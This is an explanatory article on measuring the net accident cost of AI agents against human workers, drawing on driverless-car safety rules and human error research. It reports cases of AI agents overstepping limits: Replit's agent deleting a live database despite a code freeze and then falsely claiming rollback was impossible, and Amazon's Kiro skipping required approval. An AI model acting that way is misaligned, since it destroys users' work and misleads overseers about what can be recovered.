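# Net accident cost of AI agents compared with human workers doing the same tasks

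## What counts as an agent accident, and what gross and net cost mean

The net accident cost of AI agents is the cost of the accidents they cause at work minus the cost of the accidents people would have caused doing the same work. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or driving a car, and not only by producing text. Agents and employees both delete files, email the wrong people and ship faulty code, so nobody can tell from a list of agent accidents alone whether giving work to agents increases or reduces harm.

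In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a company whose users make software by describing it in ordinary language. After nine days, by SaaStr's own account, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change, and had typed the warning eleven times in capital letters. The agent then generated a false message that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post of 19 July, in which he wrote that the rollback had worked.

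The agent's own messages are a poor guide to what this accident cost. Fortune (2025) quotes one about "months of work" destroyed in seconds, but Lemkin had been working on the project for nine days. Since the data was recovered, the remaining costs are Lemkin's lost hours, the time the app stood without its data, and some damage to Replit's reputation. No published account gives a figure for any of these. The Register reported that Lemkin had also run up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days, but those were for the work itself, and he would have owed them without the accident. According to NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised him a refund for the trouble, which would move the cost from Lemkin to Replit without changing the total.

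Human workers also delete live data by mistake. On 31 January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects for other organisations, meant to clear a secondary database server but ran the deletion on the primary one. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that the engineer stopped the command within a second or two, by which time about 300 GB had gone. There were no regular backups to restore because a version mismatch had made the backup program fail, and a mail server had rejected the warning emails. The site was down for about 18 hours, and the company estimated that it had permanently lost data on at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts. The rest survived because an engineer had happened to take a snapshot by hand about six hours earlier for an unrelated test.

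The human accident was plainly the worse of the two. That is almost no evidence about agents and people in general, because neither case comes with a count of the database jobs that the same kind of worker finished without an accident. Comparing the cost of the Replit deletion with the cost of employing people who sometimes do the same requires accident rates, which can't be calculated until the terms are defined.

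### Agents, accidents and misalignment

Definitions of an agent differ mostly over how much independence a system needs. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) requires only "some degree of autonomy", while the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the term for systems that plan and act with little to no human oversight. The looser definition suits a cost comparison better because a person approves the steps in much agent work, and accidents still happen there. In the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, all twelve of their failure types occurred at both low and high autonomy. They also argue that the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on how it is deployed. An accident rate therefore applies to an agent in a particular set-up, including its permissions and backups.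 When Lemkin used Replit's agent, it worked on the same database as the live app; Replit's current documentation describes agent sessions that connect to a separate development database. For measuring accidents, these are two different agents, even if the underlying model is the same.

A routine accident is unintended harm done by an agent or a person in the course of ordinary work. Only harm that has happened counts. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public records and separates realized harm from demonstrated capability. The Replit deletion counts as realized harm because it caused data loss. Researchers also showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented harm to any customer, so that record counts as a demonstration. Demonstrations should concern security staff, but they add nothing to accident costs.

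The harm also has to follow from what the worker did. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, requires a direct link between a system's behaviour and the harm. Kumar and colleagues exclude 36 records in which a person acted on an AI system's output, because the agent itself took no action. Attacks are also excluded, because someone intended the harm. This applies when an agent carries out an instruction that a criminal hid in a web page, and when a clerk pays a false invoice because of a fraudulent email, so a comparison that excludes one of these losses must exclude the other. The registry holds 92 safety failures with no adversary, which are the closest to routine accidents. Negligence still counts, because careless employees are a large part of what an agent should be measured against. Intent comes in degrees, as Hoffmann points out, and people cause plenty of harm by failing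 to think about an obvious consequence.

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers and users did not want it to have. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend, from a mistake, in which the system does not know its outputs will lead to such harm. Their example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line by overloading it, unaware that the line needs maintenance. They grant that real cases can mix the categories. People could argue over the Replit case because the agent deleted data against an explicit instruction, but it fits better among the accidents, since the published accounts describe no aim that losing the data would have served.

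### From accidents to a cost

The unit of exposure is what accidents are divided by to get a rate, such as a mile, a task, or a code change. Public incident catalogues cannot provide the number of these units. Kumar and colleagues write that theirs has no deployment denominators, and Hoffmann warns that a database built on press reports overrepresents whatever attracts attention. In the registry, 81 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, or 24%, involved realized harm. This is a share of disclosed events, many of which are security researchers' findings, so it does not measure how often an agent's tasks end badly.

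Given a proper unit, the accident cost per task is

$$c = p \times L,$$

where *p* is the probability that a task ends in an accident and *L* is the average loss when it does. Let the subscript *A* stand for agents and *H* for humans. If agents do *N* tasks in a year, then

$$\text{gross accident cost} = N \times p_A \times L_A .$$

This is the full cost of all accidents that agents cause, with nothing subtracted. The human baseline is the pair *p_H* and *L_H*, the rate and severity of accidents when people do the same tasks under comparable conditions. If people would otherwise have done *R* of the *N* tasks, then

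$$\text{net accident cost} = N \times p_A \times L_A \; - \; R \times p_H \times L_H .$$

Net cost, unlike gross cost, can be negative, which means that the accidents avoided would have cost more than the accidents that happened. If people would have done all the work (*R* = *N*, which excludes extra tasks done only because agents made them cheap), the sign depends only on the accident cost per task, and agents add harm exactly when *p_A* × *L_A* is larger than *p_H* × *L_H*. An agent that has accidents half as often as a person therefore still adds harm if its average accident costs more than twice as much.

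Measuring *p* and *L* separately is useful because they depend on different things. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran 22 scripted mistakes against four relational database systems, without using an AI model. With the vendors' minimum backup arrangements in place, the recovery drill undid every loss of protected rows, even though the mistakes were the same. Backups also affected the loss in real accidents. In February 2026, as Kaya and colleagues recount, a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted a production database and its automated snapshots, and the data was recovered a day later from a copy that Amazon's support staff held internally. GitLab's engineer could not recover the data from the regular backups. Much of the difference in cost between deletions comes from backup arrangements made long before, whether a person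 or an agent issued the command.

The worker's conduct after the mistake matters too, and here the agent did badly. SaaStr writes that the agent's false message about the rollback nearly prevented the recovery, which would have made the loss permanent. Masad's explanation, in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, was that the agent lacked access to the proper internal documents. Documentation was also a problem in the human case. The copying tool that the GitLab engineers were using waits silently until the primary server responds, but the company's runbooks did not clearly mention this. An engineer who suspected that leftover files were blocking the copy wiped the directory.

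### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. An agent does 10,000 routine database jobs a year for a firm. One job in 1,000 ends in an accident, and the average accident costs $2,000, so the gross accident cost is $2 a job, or $20,000 a year. On the same jobs, the firm's own staff would have had an accident in one job in 500, at $1,500 each, which is $3 a job, or $30,000 a year. The net accident cost is $20,000 − $30,000 = −$10,000 a year.

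The firm has ten agent accidents a year to explain to its customers, all of them real. It is also $10,000 better off on accidents than it would have been, and there is no contradiction between the two. Now double the agent's average loss to $4,000. Gross cost rises to $40,000 and net cost to +$10,000, although the agent still has half as many accidents as the staff would have had. (Neither figure covers wages, fees or the value of faster work. Those belong in the decision whether to use the agent, but they are not accident costs.)

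The firm can find the $20,000 in its own records if it keeps good ones. The $30,000 isn't recorded anywhere because those accidents never happened, so net cost always depends on an assumption about who would have done the work and how. The next table, also invented, uses the same agent with the same $20,000 of accidents and changes only that assumption.

| Who would have done the 10,000 jobs | Accident rate | Average loss | Human accident cost | Net accident cost of the agent |
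| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The firm's usual staff | 1 in 500 | $1,500 | $30,000 | −$10,000 |
| Senior engineers, with a colleague checking each job | 1 in 2,000 | $1,500 | $7,500 | +$12,500 |
| An overstretched team in a busy season | 1 in 250 | $1,500 | $60,000 | −$40,000 |

The right comparison for Lemkin's app is unclear, because without the agent he might have hired a developer, tried to write it himself, or dropped the idea. If he had dropped it, there would be no human accidents to subtract, and net cost would equal gross cost. This case is probably common among Replit's customers, since the company has promoted its tools, according to The Register, with the story of an operations manager who had no coding skills.

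The net cost of an accident depends on how a person would have done the work, as well as on who that person would have been. SaaStr half admits some blame for the shared database ("Our fault?"), because nobody there had imagined that test data and live data sat in the same place. A hired developer would quite likely have kept the two apart out of habit. Comparing the agent with a developer in Replit's old set-up is legitimate, and tests whether a person handles a dangerous arrangement more carefully than the agent did. But the net cost comes from comparing the agent with a developer in the set-up they would really have used, because that is what would have happened without the agent. The same goes for a 2025 outage that Wang and colleagues mention. Amazon had given a bug to its coding agent Kiro, which was running with an engineer's high-level permissions. Changes to live systems needed approval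 from two people, but Kiro went ahead without it, and a cloud service in mainland China was down for about thirteen hours. For the net cost, the comparison is with an engineer who would have had to get that approval.

An analyst comparing the accident costs of agents and people first chooses the count, gross or net, that fits the decision. The analyst then measures how often and how badly each errs at the same task, compares the total costs, and reports the result alongside the assumption about who would otherwise have done the work.

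## Decide whether the question calls for a gross or a net count

Compensation, fault-finding and emergency planning all need the gross count. A customer whose records an agent has deleted wants to know what the deletion cost her and who will pay, and it doesn't help her that the firm's staff used to delete records more often. When investigators look for fault, the accident has the same cause whether or not a person would have had some other accident that week. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that San Francisco's emergency services recorded at least 55 cases of driverless taxis interfering with their work, a count that the fire department later put at 74. If a fire crew is stuck behind a stopped taxi, any crashes that the fleet prevented elsewhere don't shorten the delay.

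A net count suits decisions between alternatives. A firm choosing between an agent and an employee will have accidents either way, so it needs to know the difference in accidents between them. The same is true of a government asking whether automation makes its citizens safer, and of anyone weighing routine accidents against the other risks of AI.

### The case for subtracting human accidents

Leaving out the human baseline amounts to setting *p_H* to zero, as if human workers never made mistakes. A manager at the invented firm who looks only at the agent's $20,000 of accidents might give the database jobs back to staff whose accidents cost $30,000, which would raise the firm's accident costs by $10,000.

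People also make the opposite mistake of subtracting all the human accidents without counting the ones machines cause. For example, advocates of driverless cars have promised to cut road deaths by 90 to 94%. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, trace the higher figure to the share of deaths in which human error was the immediate cause. The promise holds only if removing the human driver prevents every one of those deaths and the machines add no new kinds of crash.

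The argument for netting became a licensing rule in automated driving. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace the rule to a 2017 report by an ethics commission that Germany's transport ministry set up. The commission wrote that licensing an automated system is not justifiable unless it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". It called this a positive balance of risks, and positive risk balance is now the usual name for the requirement that a system cause no more harm overall than human drivers. The commission held that risks technology cannot avoid may be acceptable once the balance is positive. Its other rules gave less weight to totals. For instance, the car may not sacrifice a bystander to save its passengers in an unavoidable crash. The car industry mostly adopted the rule about total harm,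 and Waymo and Cruise, two driverless taxi companies, made it the main criterion in their safety messages.

*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, 2023) lists several rules that other industries use to decide whether a risk is acceptable. One of them, GAMAB (from the French for "generally at least as good as"), comes from the railways and requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one. It is a net rule because the existing system's accidents set the limit. Positive risk balance applies much the same idea to automated driving, with human drivers as the baseline.

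Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) sets a fixed ceiling on added risk. It starts from the yearly death rate of the safest age group, children of about 5 to 15, which the European railway standard EN 50126 puts at 2 in 10,000. On the usual reading, a new technical system may add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 death a year per 100,000 people. The rule doesn't subtract the deaths that the system prevents, so it uses a gross count. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, puts deaths on American roads at about 40,000 a year, or roughly 12 per 100,000 people. A driverless fleet that replaced every human driver and halved that number would pass a net test but still cause about six times as many deaths as MEM allows.

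The British rule, ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), requires whoever creates a risk to keep reducing it until a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. ALARP isn't a net test either, because it compares the remaining risk with the cost of removing it and ignores the accidents the displaced worker would have caused. An agent with half the human accident rate therefore fails if its developer leaves a cheap fix undone, and in principle it could pass with twice the human rate if its developer had already done everything reasonable.

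A net count for a whole society sometimes has to subtract accidents other than those of a person doing the same task. Koopman points out that passengers who leave buses and trains for driverless cars give up a safer way to travel, and that cheap rides may put more cars on the road. He would therefore judge the technology by harm per head of population instead of per mile. This is still a net count, but it compares driverless cars with whatever people would have done without them, such as taking a bus or not travelling, instead of only with human drivers.

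### Where a good average misleads

Koopman is an engineer and Widen a professor of law. They accept positive risk balance as a necessary condition for putting a computer driver on the road and deny that it is sufficient. Their full list has six criteria:

- a positive balance against human driving in comparable conditions and comparable vehicles
- no transfer of risk onto disadvantaged or vulnerable groups
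- next to no negligent driving, together with competent defensive driving
- conformity with the industry's own safety standards
- no unreasonable risk in any single behaviour, however good the average
- attention to ethics and equity, which includes not using a test driver as a shield for a badly run test programme.

Total harm can fall while the risk to some people rises. Koopman and Widen quote another researcher's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. The same can happen in office work. Suppose the invented firm bore $25,000 of the $30,000 cost of staff accidents and its customers bore $5,000, while the agent's accidents cost the firm $4,000 and the customers $16,000. Net accident cost is still −$10,000, but the firm gains $21,000 a year and its customers, who had no say, lose $11,000.

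One answer is to calculate a separate net count for each group, which is roughly what the risk-transfer criterion requires. A 2020 European Commission report, which Koopman and Widen cite, recommends that no category of road user should face more harm than before. Choosing the groups is difficult because, even if an agent leaves everyone's true risk unchanged, chance alone will make about half the groups on any list look worse off, and a long enough list will include one whose accidents have doubled. Forbidding any increase for any group would also protect the current distribution of accidents caused by human workers, which nobody designed to be fair. Koopman's later wording, no "substantive increase" for an identifiable group, seems about right, provided that someone names the groups before looking at the data.

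On negligence, Koopman and Widen observe that courts don't recognise statistical arguments about guilt: "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide." Forty years of sober driving do not excuse a driver who runs a red light drunk. Similarly, the manufacturer of a computer driver that halves road deaths should still answer for the pedestrian it kills at a red light. They propose holding the manufacturer liable for any harm its machine causes that an attentive and unimpaired human driver, behaving reasonably, would have avoided or reduced. Replit's agent fails the equivalent test for office work, since a careful developer who had read eleven warnings in capital letters would have left the database alone.

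The reasonable driver test suits liability. It also keeps pressure on developers to improve a system that has overtaken the human average, when a purely statistical rule would ease that pressure. It can't settle whether to use the system, though, because it covers only accidents that happened and leaves out those that even a careful person would have had but the agent avoided. Since machines and people fail at different things, the safest fleet in the world could fail the test many times a year. Someone who favors a net count can therefore accept the test in full and still argue that it was never meant to replace the total.

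But legal fault should not decide which accidents go into that total. Koopman and Widen imagine driverless taxis that brake so oddly that other cars run into them twice as often as into human-driven cars. The driver behind would be legally at fault every time, even though rear-end crashes had doubled. Koopman and Widen want companies to show that their cars do better than human drivers on both at-fault crashes and all crashes.

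The remaining objection to a net count is that it can hide a single fixable defect. Suppose pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, and every remaining death happens because a driverless car has rolled through a stop sign. The average would be excellent, even though a programmer could probably fix the remaining problem in an afternoon. American regulators act on individual defects like this. Tesla had to recall cars whose software let them roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour, and regulators didn't need to know the cars' overall crash rate to require the recall. According to Koopman and Widen, the American test of unreasonable risk and the British ALARP rule both depend in practice on whether someone could have reduced a particular risk further.

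Whether to use the gross or the net count depends on how the defect can be fixed. If a software update can fix it, the net figure is no reason to delay the update, and engineers should work from the gross list of accidents sorted by cause. If the only remedy is to take the fleet off the road, the net figure matters because people will drive instead and have accidents of their own. Even a fleet with no known defects may have a bad accident total. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The roads could become more dangerous even though there might be no specific fault that a regulator could order someone to repair.

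Koopman and Widen describe another way an average can hide a bad component, which they call a risk subsidy. In their example, automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than the general fleet, but the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, and switching on the computer driver makes the same car less safe. They cite an analysis of early users of one driving feature that estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than off, even though those cars did much better than the national fleet. The error comes from the choice of baseline, so a net count still works if the baseline is right. A buyer who would otherwise drive the same new car by hand has to compare the computer driver with that. Only someone who would otherwise keep an old car without automatic emergency braking can count the whole gain.

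### Harm compared with what

To say that an agent harmed someone is already to compare what happened with something else. Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), make the comparison explicit. They choose a default action, which here would be giving the job to a person, and ask of each case how much better off the affected party would have been under it. Let *U* be how well things turn out for that party. In simplified form, expected harm *h* and expected benefit *b* are

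$$h = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; U_{\text{default}} - U_{\text{actual}})\big], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; U_{\text{actual}} - U_{\text{default}})\big].$$

If *U* depends only on accidents, the net accident cost is *h* − *b*. The same net cost can therefore come from small amounts of harm and benefit or from large amounts of both.

The invented firm shows how much the gross and net counts can differ. Its agent has 10 accidents a year at $2,000 each, and its staff would have had 20 at $1,500 each. Suppose the agent and the staff never fail on the same job. Then every agent accident is a loss the customer would have escaped, so harm is $20,000 and benefit is $30,000. Now suppose some jobs are hard for both, and the agent fails on 10 of the 20 jobs on which the staff would have failed. Each of those accidents costs only $500 more than the one it replaced, so harm is $5,000. Benefit is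 $15,000, from the 10 jobs on which only the staff would have failed. Net cost is −$10,000 in both cases. The firm can't tell from its records which case applies, because the agent and the staff never both do the same job.

Many people care about the difference. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment on betrayal aversion, a special dislike of harm from something that was supposed to protect. Participants could choose between a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working and one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. They willingly chose the first, accepting nearly double the total risk to avoid a small chance of harm from the vaccine itself. By a net count, that choice is an error. Someone who gives *h* more weight than *b* would disagree and isn't obviously confused, although the added risk in this case is large.

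Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), measure harm from a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Roughly, an act harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than both this level and what an alternative act would have produced. The default can be what the person was entitled to expect. Suppose a customer's contract promises that her records are safe, and the agent loses them on a job where the staff would have lost them too. If the default is to use the staff, there is no counterfactual harm, but if the default is what the contract promised, she has been harmed, provided that some other way of doing the job would have kept her records safe. The second answer is closer to how a court would treat her claim, and it helps explain why compensation is based on the gross figure.

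Neither account settles when one person may put another at risk. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to adding up everyone's risks and benefits, because the total can be favorable even when some people get the benefits and others bear the risks. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. By this standard, the firm's customers, who are $11,000 worse off, can fairly complain whatever the net figure is. If the firm passed on $12,000 of its $21,000 gain through better guarantees or lower prices, both sides would be better off. That remedy works for lost data, but much less well for deaths, because the person owed the money is gone. It works least well when the benefits go to people in the future. Koopman and Widen note that early deployment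 exposes today's road users to extra risk so that tomorrow's may be safer, and the people who die in the learning period get nothing in return.

### The careful and competent driver in law

Several laws compare automated vehicles with a good driver rather than an average one. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) covers the main texts. A United Nations regulation and the corresponding European Union rules treat a risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the Secretary of State to draw up safety principles ensuring that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a standard of conduct. The principles must also aim to make road safety in Great Britain better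 than it would be without the vehicles, which is a full net test.

In early 2025, Nolte and colleagues knew of no regulations that put the British Act into practice. That June, the government said it would allow pilot services from spring 2026 and aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. The numerical standard for "careful and competent" will therefore depend on the safety principles.

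German regulation is less consistent. One clause would let a vehicle operate if it does not significantly endanger people beyond the usual risk of local traffic, but the requirements for test cases include evidence that it is safer than human-driven vehicles. Under another clause, its operation must not endanger life and limb at all. Read literally, this clause uses a gross count with a limit of zero, and Nolte and colleagues point out that no automated vehicle could meet it.

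Using the average driver instead of the careful driver as the benchmark makes the baseline death rate nearly three times as high. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* reports 42,795 American traffic deaths over about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, or one per 75 million miles. That rate includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers. For unimpaired drivers, it cites Koopman's round estimate of one death per 200 million miles. A driverless car with one death per 100 million miles would have 25% fewer deaths than the average driver but twice as many as the unimpaired one. If "careful and competent" means something like unimpaired, the law would keep that car off the road, even though the car would save lives wherever it replaced average drivers.

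That result may still be defensible. A legislature can decide not to use drunk driving as the standard for a commercial product, but it then has to accept the deaths that the rejected car would have prevented. A firm makes the same choice if it holds its agent to the standard of senior engineers when an overstretched team would otherwise have done the work.

### Do people ask too much of machines?

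Members of the public ask for more safety than the law does. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept traffic risks of varying frequency from either self-driving or human-driven vehicles. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe to be accepted at the same rate. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundredth of the current one. One of the researchers said in an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, that a single survey was not conclusive. *Self-driving vehicles against human drivers* reports four later studies in China and South Korea, which found the same factor of four to five in both countries.

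Shariff and colleagues asked Americans how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. In their first study, with 1,745 respondents, only 11% said they would ride in one that was 10% safer than the average driver. The typical respondent also believed that 66% of accidents would be avoided if everyone drove as they did. That scale didn't let people rate themselves below average, so a second study of 896 people used percentile ranks. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers. People who rated their own driving more highly wanted the car to be safer before they would ride in it.

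In a third study, 1,925 participants recruited online wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers on average, compared with 68% for a human driver. Half the participants first read about people's tendency to think they are better than average. This lowered their rating of their own driving by 12 percentile points and reduced the safety they required of a human driver. It had no detectable effect on the safety they required of a self-driving car, so overrating their own driving can't fully explain that requirement. All the answers were about hypothetical rides, and Shariff and colleagues warn that people may behave quite differently when faced with actual self-driving cars.

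The extra demand may reflect bias. The self-ratings plainly contain some, since half of all drivers can't be in the top quarter. The questions also stated the level of safety as a fact, so someone who accepts that a car and a taxi driver are equally safe, and still wants the taxi driver, is not reacting to a difference in the chance of a crash. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026), a survey analysis, also suggests that people don't simply net AI crashes against human ones. If they did, those who worry most about the drivers around them should be the keenest on AI drivers. Worried respondents did rate AI driving slightly higher for that reason, but they were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

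But people may not believe the safety claims in a questionnaire, and often they would be right not to. In the Chinese and Korean studies, lower trust, rather than stronger negative feelings, explained why people accepted less risk from a self-driving vehicle with the same safety record. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, explain why low trust can be sensible. A developer cannot confirm before launch that a car has a lower death rate than human drivers, because deaths are so rare that confirmation would take far more miles than anyone can test. Each software update raises the question again. A fleet also runs the same driving software in every car, so unlike human drivers, it is open to shared failure, in which one fault makes many copies fail in the same way at once.

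Doubt about safety tests can justify demanding that a car test much safer than a human driver. Suppose that tests put a car's accident rate at a quarter of the human rate, but there is a one in five chance that they missed something and the true rate is four times the human one. The expected rate is then 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1, the same as the human rate. Someone with those beliefs would be right to require the car to test four times as safe before treating it as an equal. If the bad case were five times the human rate, no test result could bring the expected rate below the human one. A person could therefore demand a factor of four or five, or even a hundred, without disliking machines. They would have to be quite pessimistic about the tests, though, and one in five looks too high for a fleet with a long public record.

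Demands that come from uncertainty should fall as independent evidence about a system builds up, while demands that come from bias should not. The surveys can't tell the two explanations apart, because each measured opinion only once, mostly before the public had much evidence. Uncertainty also weakens a well-known argument for releasing self-driving cars early. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by Kalra and Groves, of the RAND Corporation, that releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting for near-perfection, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over thirty years. Koopman and Wagner note that this calculation assumes the car's safety at release is known. If the 10% is a guess with wide error bars, early release is a gamble with a good expected result, and it may still be worth taking. A regulator therefore needs the net figure with its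 range, and passengers can reasonably ask for a margin of safety.

### Which count for which decision

| Decision | Count | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compensate a victim | Gross, for the single case | Accidents prevented elsewhere don't reduce this person's loss |
| Find and fix faults | Gross, sorted by cause | A good average can hide a defect that is cheap to repair |
| Size emergency response or support staff | Gross, with agents' and people's accidents together | Someone has to attend to every accident |
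| Judge negligence | Neither; the single case against a careful person | A good record elsewhere does not excuse careless conduct |
| Choose between an agent and a worker | Net, against whoever would really do the job | Both have accidents, and only the difference depends on the choice |
| Suspend an agent after an accident | Net, over the period of the suspension | People will do the work meanwhile and make mistakes of their own |
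| Judge whether automation makes society safer | Net, including extra activity and the safer options it displaces | Harm per task can fall while total harm rises |
| Check whether risk has moved onto other people | Net, for each group named in advance | A lower total can contain a higher risk for some |
| Release a new system on thin evidence | Net, with its range | The expected balance can turn on a small chance of a very bad failure rate |

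## Measure how often and how badly people err at the task

A net count needs a human baseline, so the analyst has to find out how often people have accidents at the task and what those accidents cost. Published research mostly measures errors. An error is not yet an accident, because a colleague may catch it or it may do no harm. The human accident rate is

$$p_H = e \times s \times h,$$

where *e* is the probability that a person makes an error on the task, *s* is the share of errors that survive checking, and *h* is the share of surviving errors that cause a loss. An analyst who treats a published error rate as if it were *p_H* will overstate the accidents people would have had, which makes the agent look too good.

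### Where human error rates come from

In a controlled study, researchers give people a task with a known answer and count the mistakes. They can find every error, but the tasks are usually short and the participants are often students with little at stake. Audits examine work that people did as part of their normal jobs, so the conditions are real, but auditors can count only the errors they find. Incident records can cover years of work at little extra cost, but they contain only what somebody noticed and chose to report.

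Human reliability analysis, which grew up in nuclear power and other hazardous industries, estimates error rates for tasks that nobody has measured. The analyst starts from a typical rate for that kind of task and adjusts it for the conditions. One widely used version is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jerry Williams, a human factors specialist, proposed in 1985. It has nine types of task, each with a nominal error probability, and 38 error-producing conditions, each with a maximum multiplier. The analyst judges how far each condition applies, from 0 to 1. In simplified notation, the formula that Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues (2021), in *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART*, give is

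$$P = P_0 \times \prod_i \big[(M_i - 1)\,A_i + 1\big],$$

where *P*₀ is the nominal probability, *M* a condition's maximum multiplier and *A* the proportion of it that applies.

For the database jobs at the invented firm, the closest task type is restoring a system or shifting it to a new state by following procedures, with some checking. Its nominal error probability is 0.003. Suppose a fairly new employee does the job in a busy week, and a colleague checks most of the results.

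| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Proportion that applies | Resulting factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortage of time to find and correct errors | 11 | 0.2 | (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3 |
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.5 | (3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2 |
| Little or no independent checking | 3 | 0.25 | (3 − 1) × 0.25 + 1 = 1.5 |

The error probability is 0.003 × 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.027, or about one job in 37. The firm's overstretched team had an accident on one job in 250, so if this error rate is right, about 15% of its errors ended in a loss.

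The result depends heavily on judgement. If the analyst had put the shortage of time at 0.5 instead of 0.2, the error probability would have doubled. The choice of task type can matter even more. Aceves-Gonzalez, Caro-Rojas and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the impact of label design*, asked eight experienced nurses to classify the job of giving medicine to a newborn in intensive care. Some of them wanted to call it a complex task requiring great skill, though the group eventually agreed on a completely familiar, routine one. In the table that Aghaei and colleagues print, the nominal probabilities for those two types are 0.16 and 0.0004, a difference of 400 times. (The nurses used a revised version that puts the routine task at 0.002.)

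The evidence for these multipliers is uneven. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, reviewed about 25,000 papers and found 180 with usable error data and at least ten people in each condition. They judged 32 of the 38 original conditions fit for purpose, but some of these had no new evidence, and Williams was reviewing his own method. They also added distraction, which can multiply errors by up to four, and time of day, with people about 2.4 times as unreliable at 3 a.m. as at 4 p.m. THERP, an older method described in Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), also multiplies nominal error rates by factors for stress and inexperience. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since acknowledged that many conventional methods lack the data to deal with emerging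 technologies.

Such calculations are better for adjusting a measured error rate than for replacing one. A firm that has measured its error rate in a quiet month can use the multipliers to guess the rate in a busy one. It shouldn't choose between an agent and its staff based on a rate that nobody has observed.

### Spreadsheets and data entry

Building spreadsheets is one of the most closely studied office tasks. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) brings together decades of results. People usually make errors 1% to 5% of the time on simple but nontrivial mental actions, such as writing, calculating or entering a line of code. The average error rate for spreadsheets falls within that range, at 3.9% of cells across 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people worked alone on a variety of tasks.

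People who get 96% of cells right still produce mostly faulty spreadsheets. If a proportion *p* of the distinct formulas contains errors, then, as *Correctness is not enough* (2008) sets out, a spreadsheet with *n* such formulas has a probability of

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

of containing at least one. At 3.9%, this comes to 63% for 25 formulas and 98% for 100, assuming that errors occur independently. Audits of spreadsheets in actual use agree. Panko lists 85 intensive inspections, most of them by commercial auditors, which took several days per spreadsheet and found errors in 94%.

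That 94% depends partly on how thoroughly the auditors searched. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports a larger set of audits that found errors in only 24% of 367 spreadsheets, and most of the older audits used techniques unlikely to catch even half the errors. The figure also depends on which spreadsheets were audited. *Correctness is not enough* warns that auditors may see mainly spreadsheets that someone already suspects, or important ones that have already had more scrutiny. The error rate also changes with what counts as one error. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) describes an audit of 50 working spreadsheets in which the average error affected about ten cells, so counting affected cells gives about ten times as many errors as counting mistakes.

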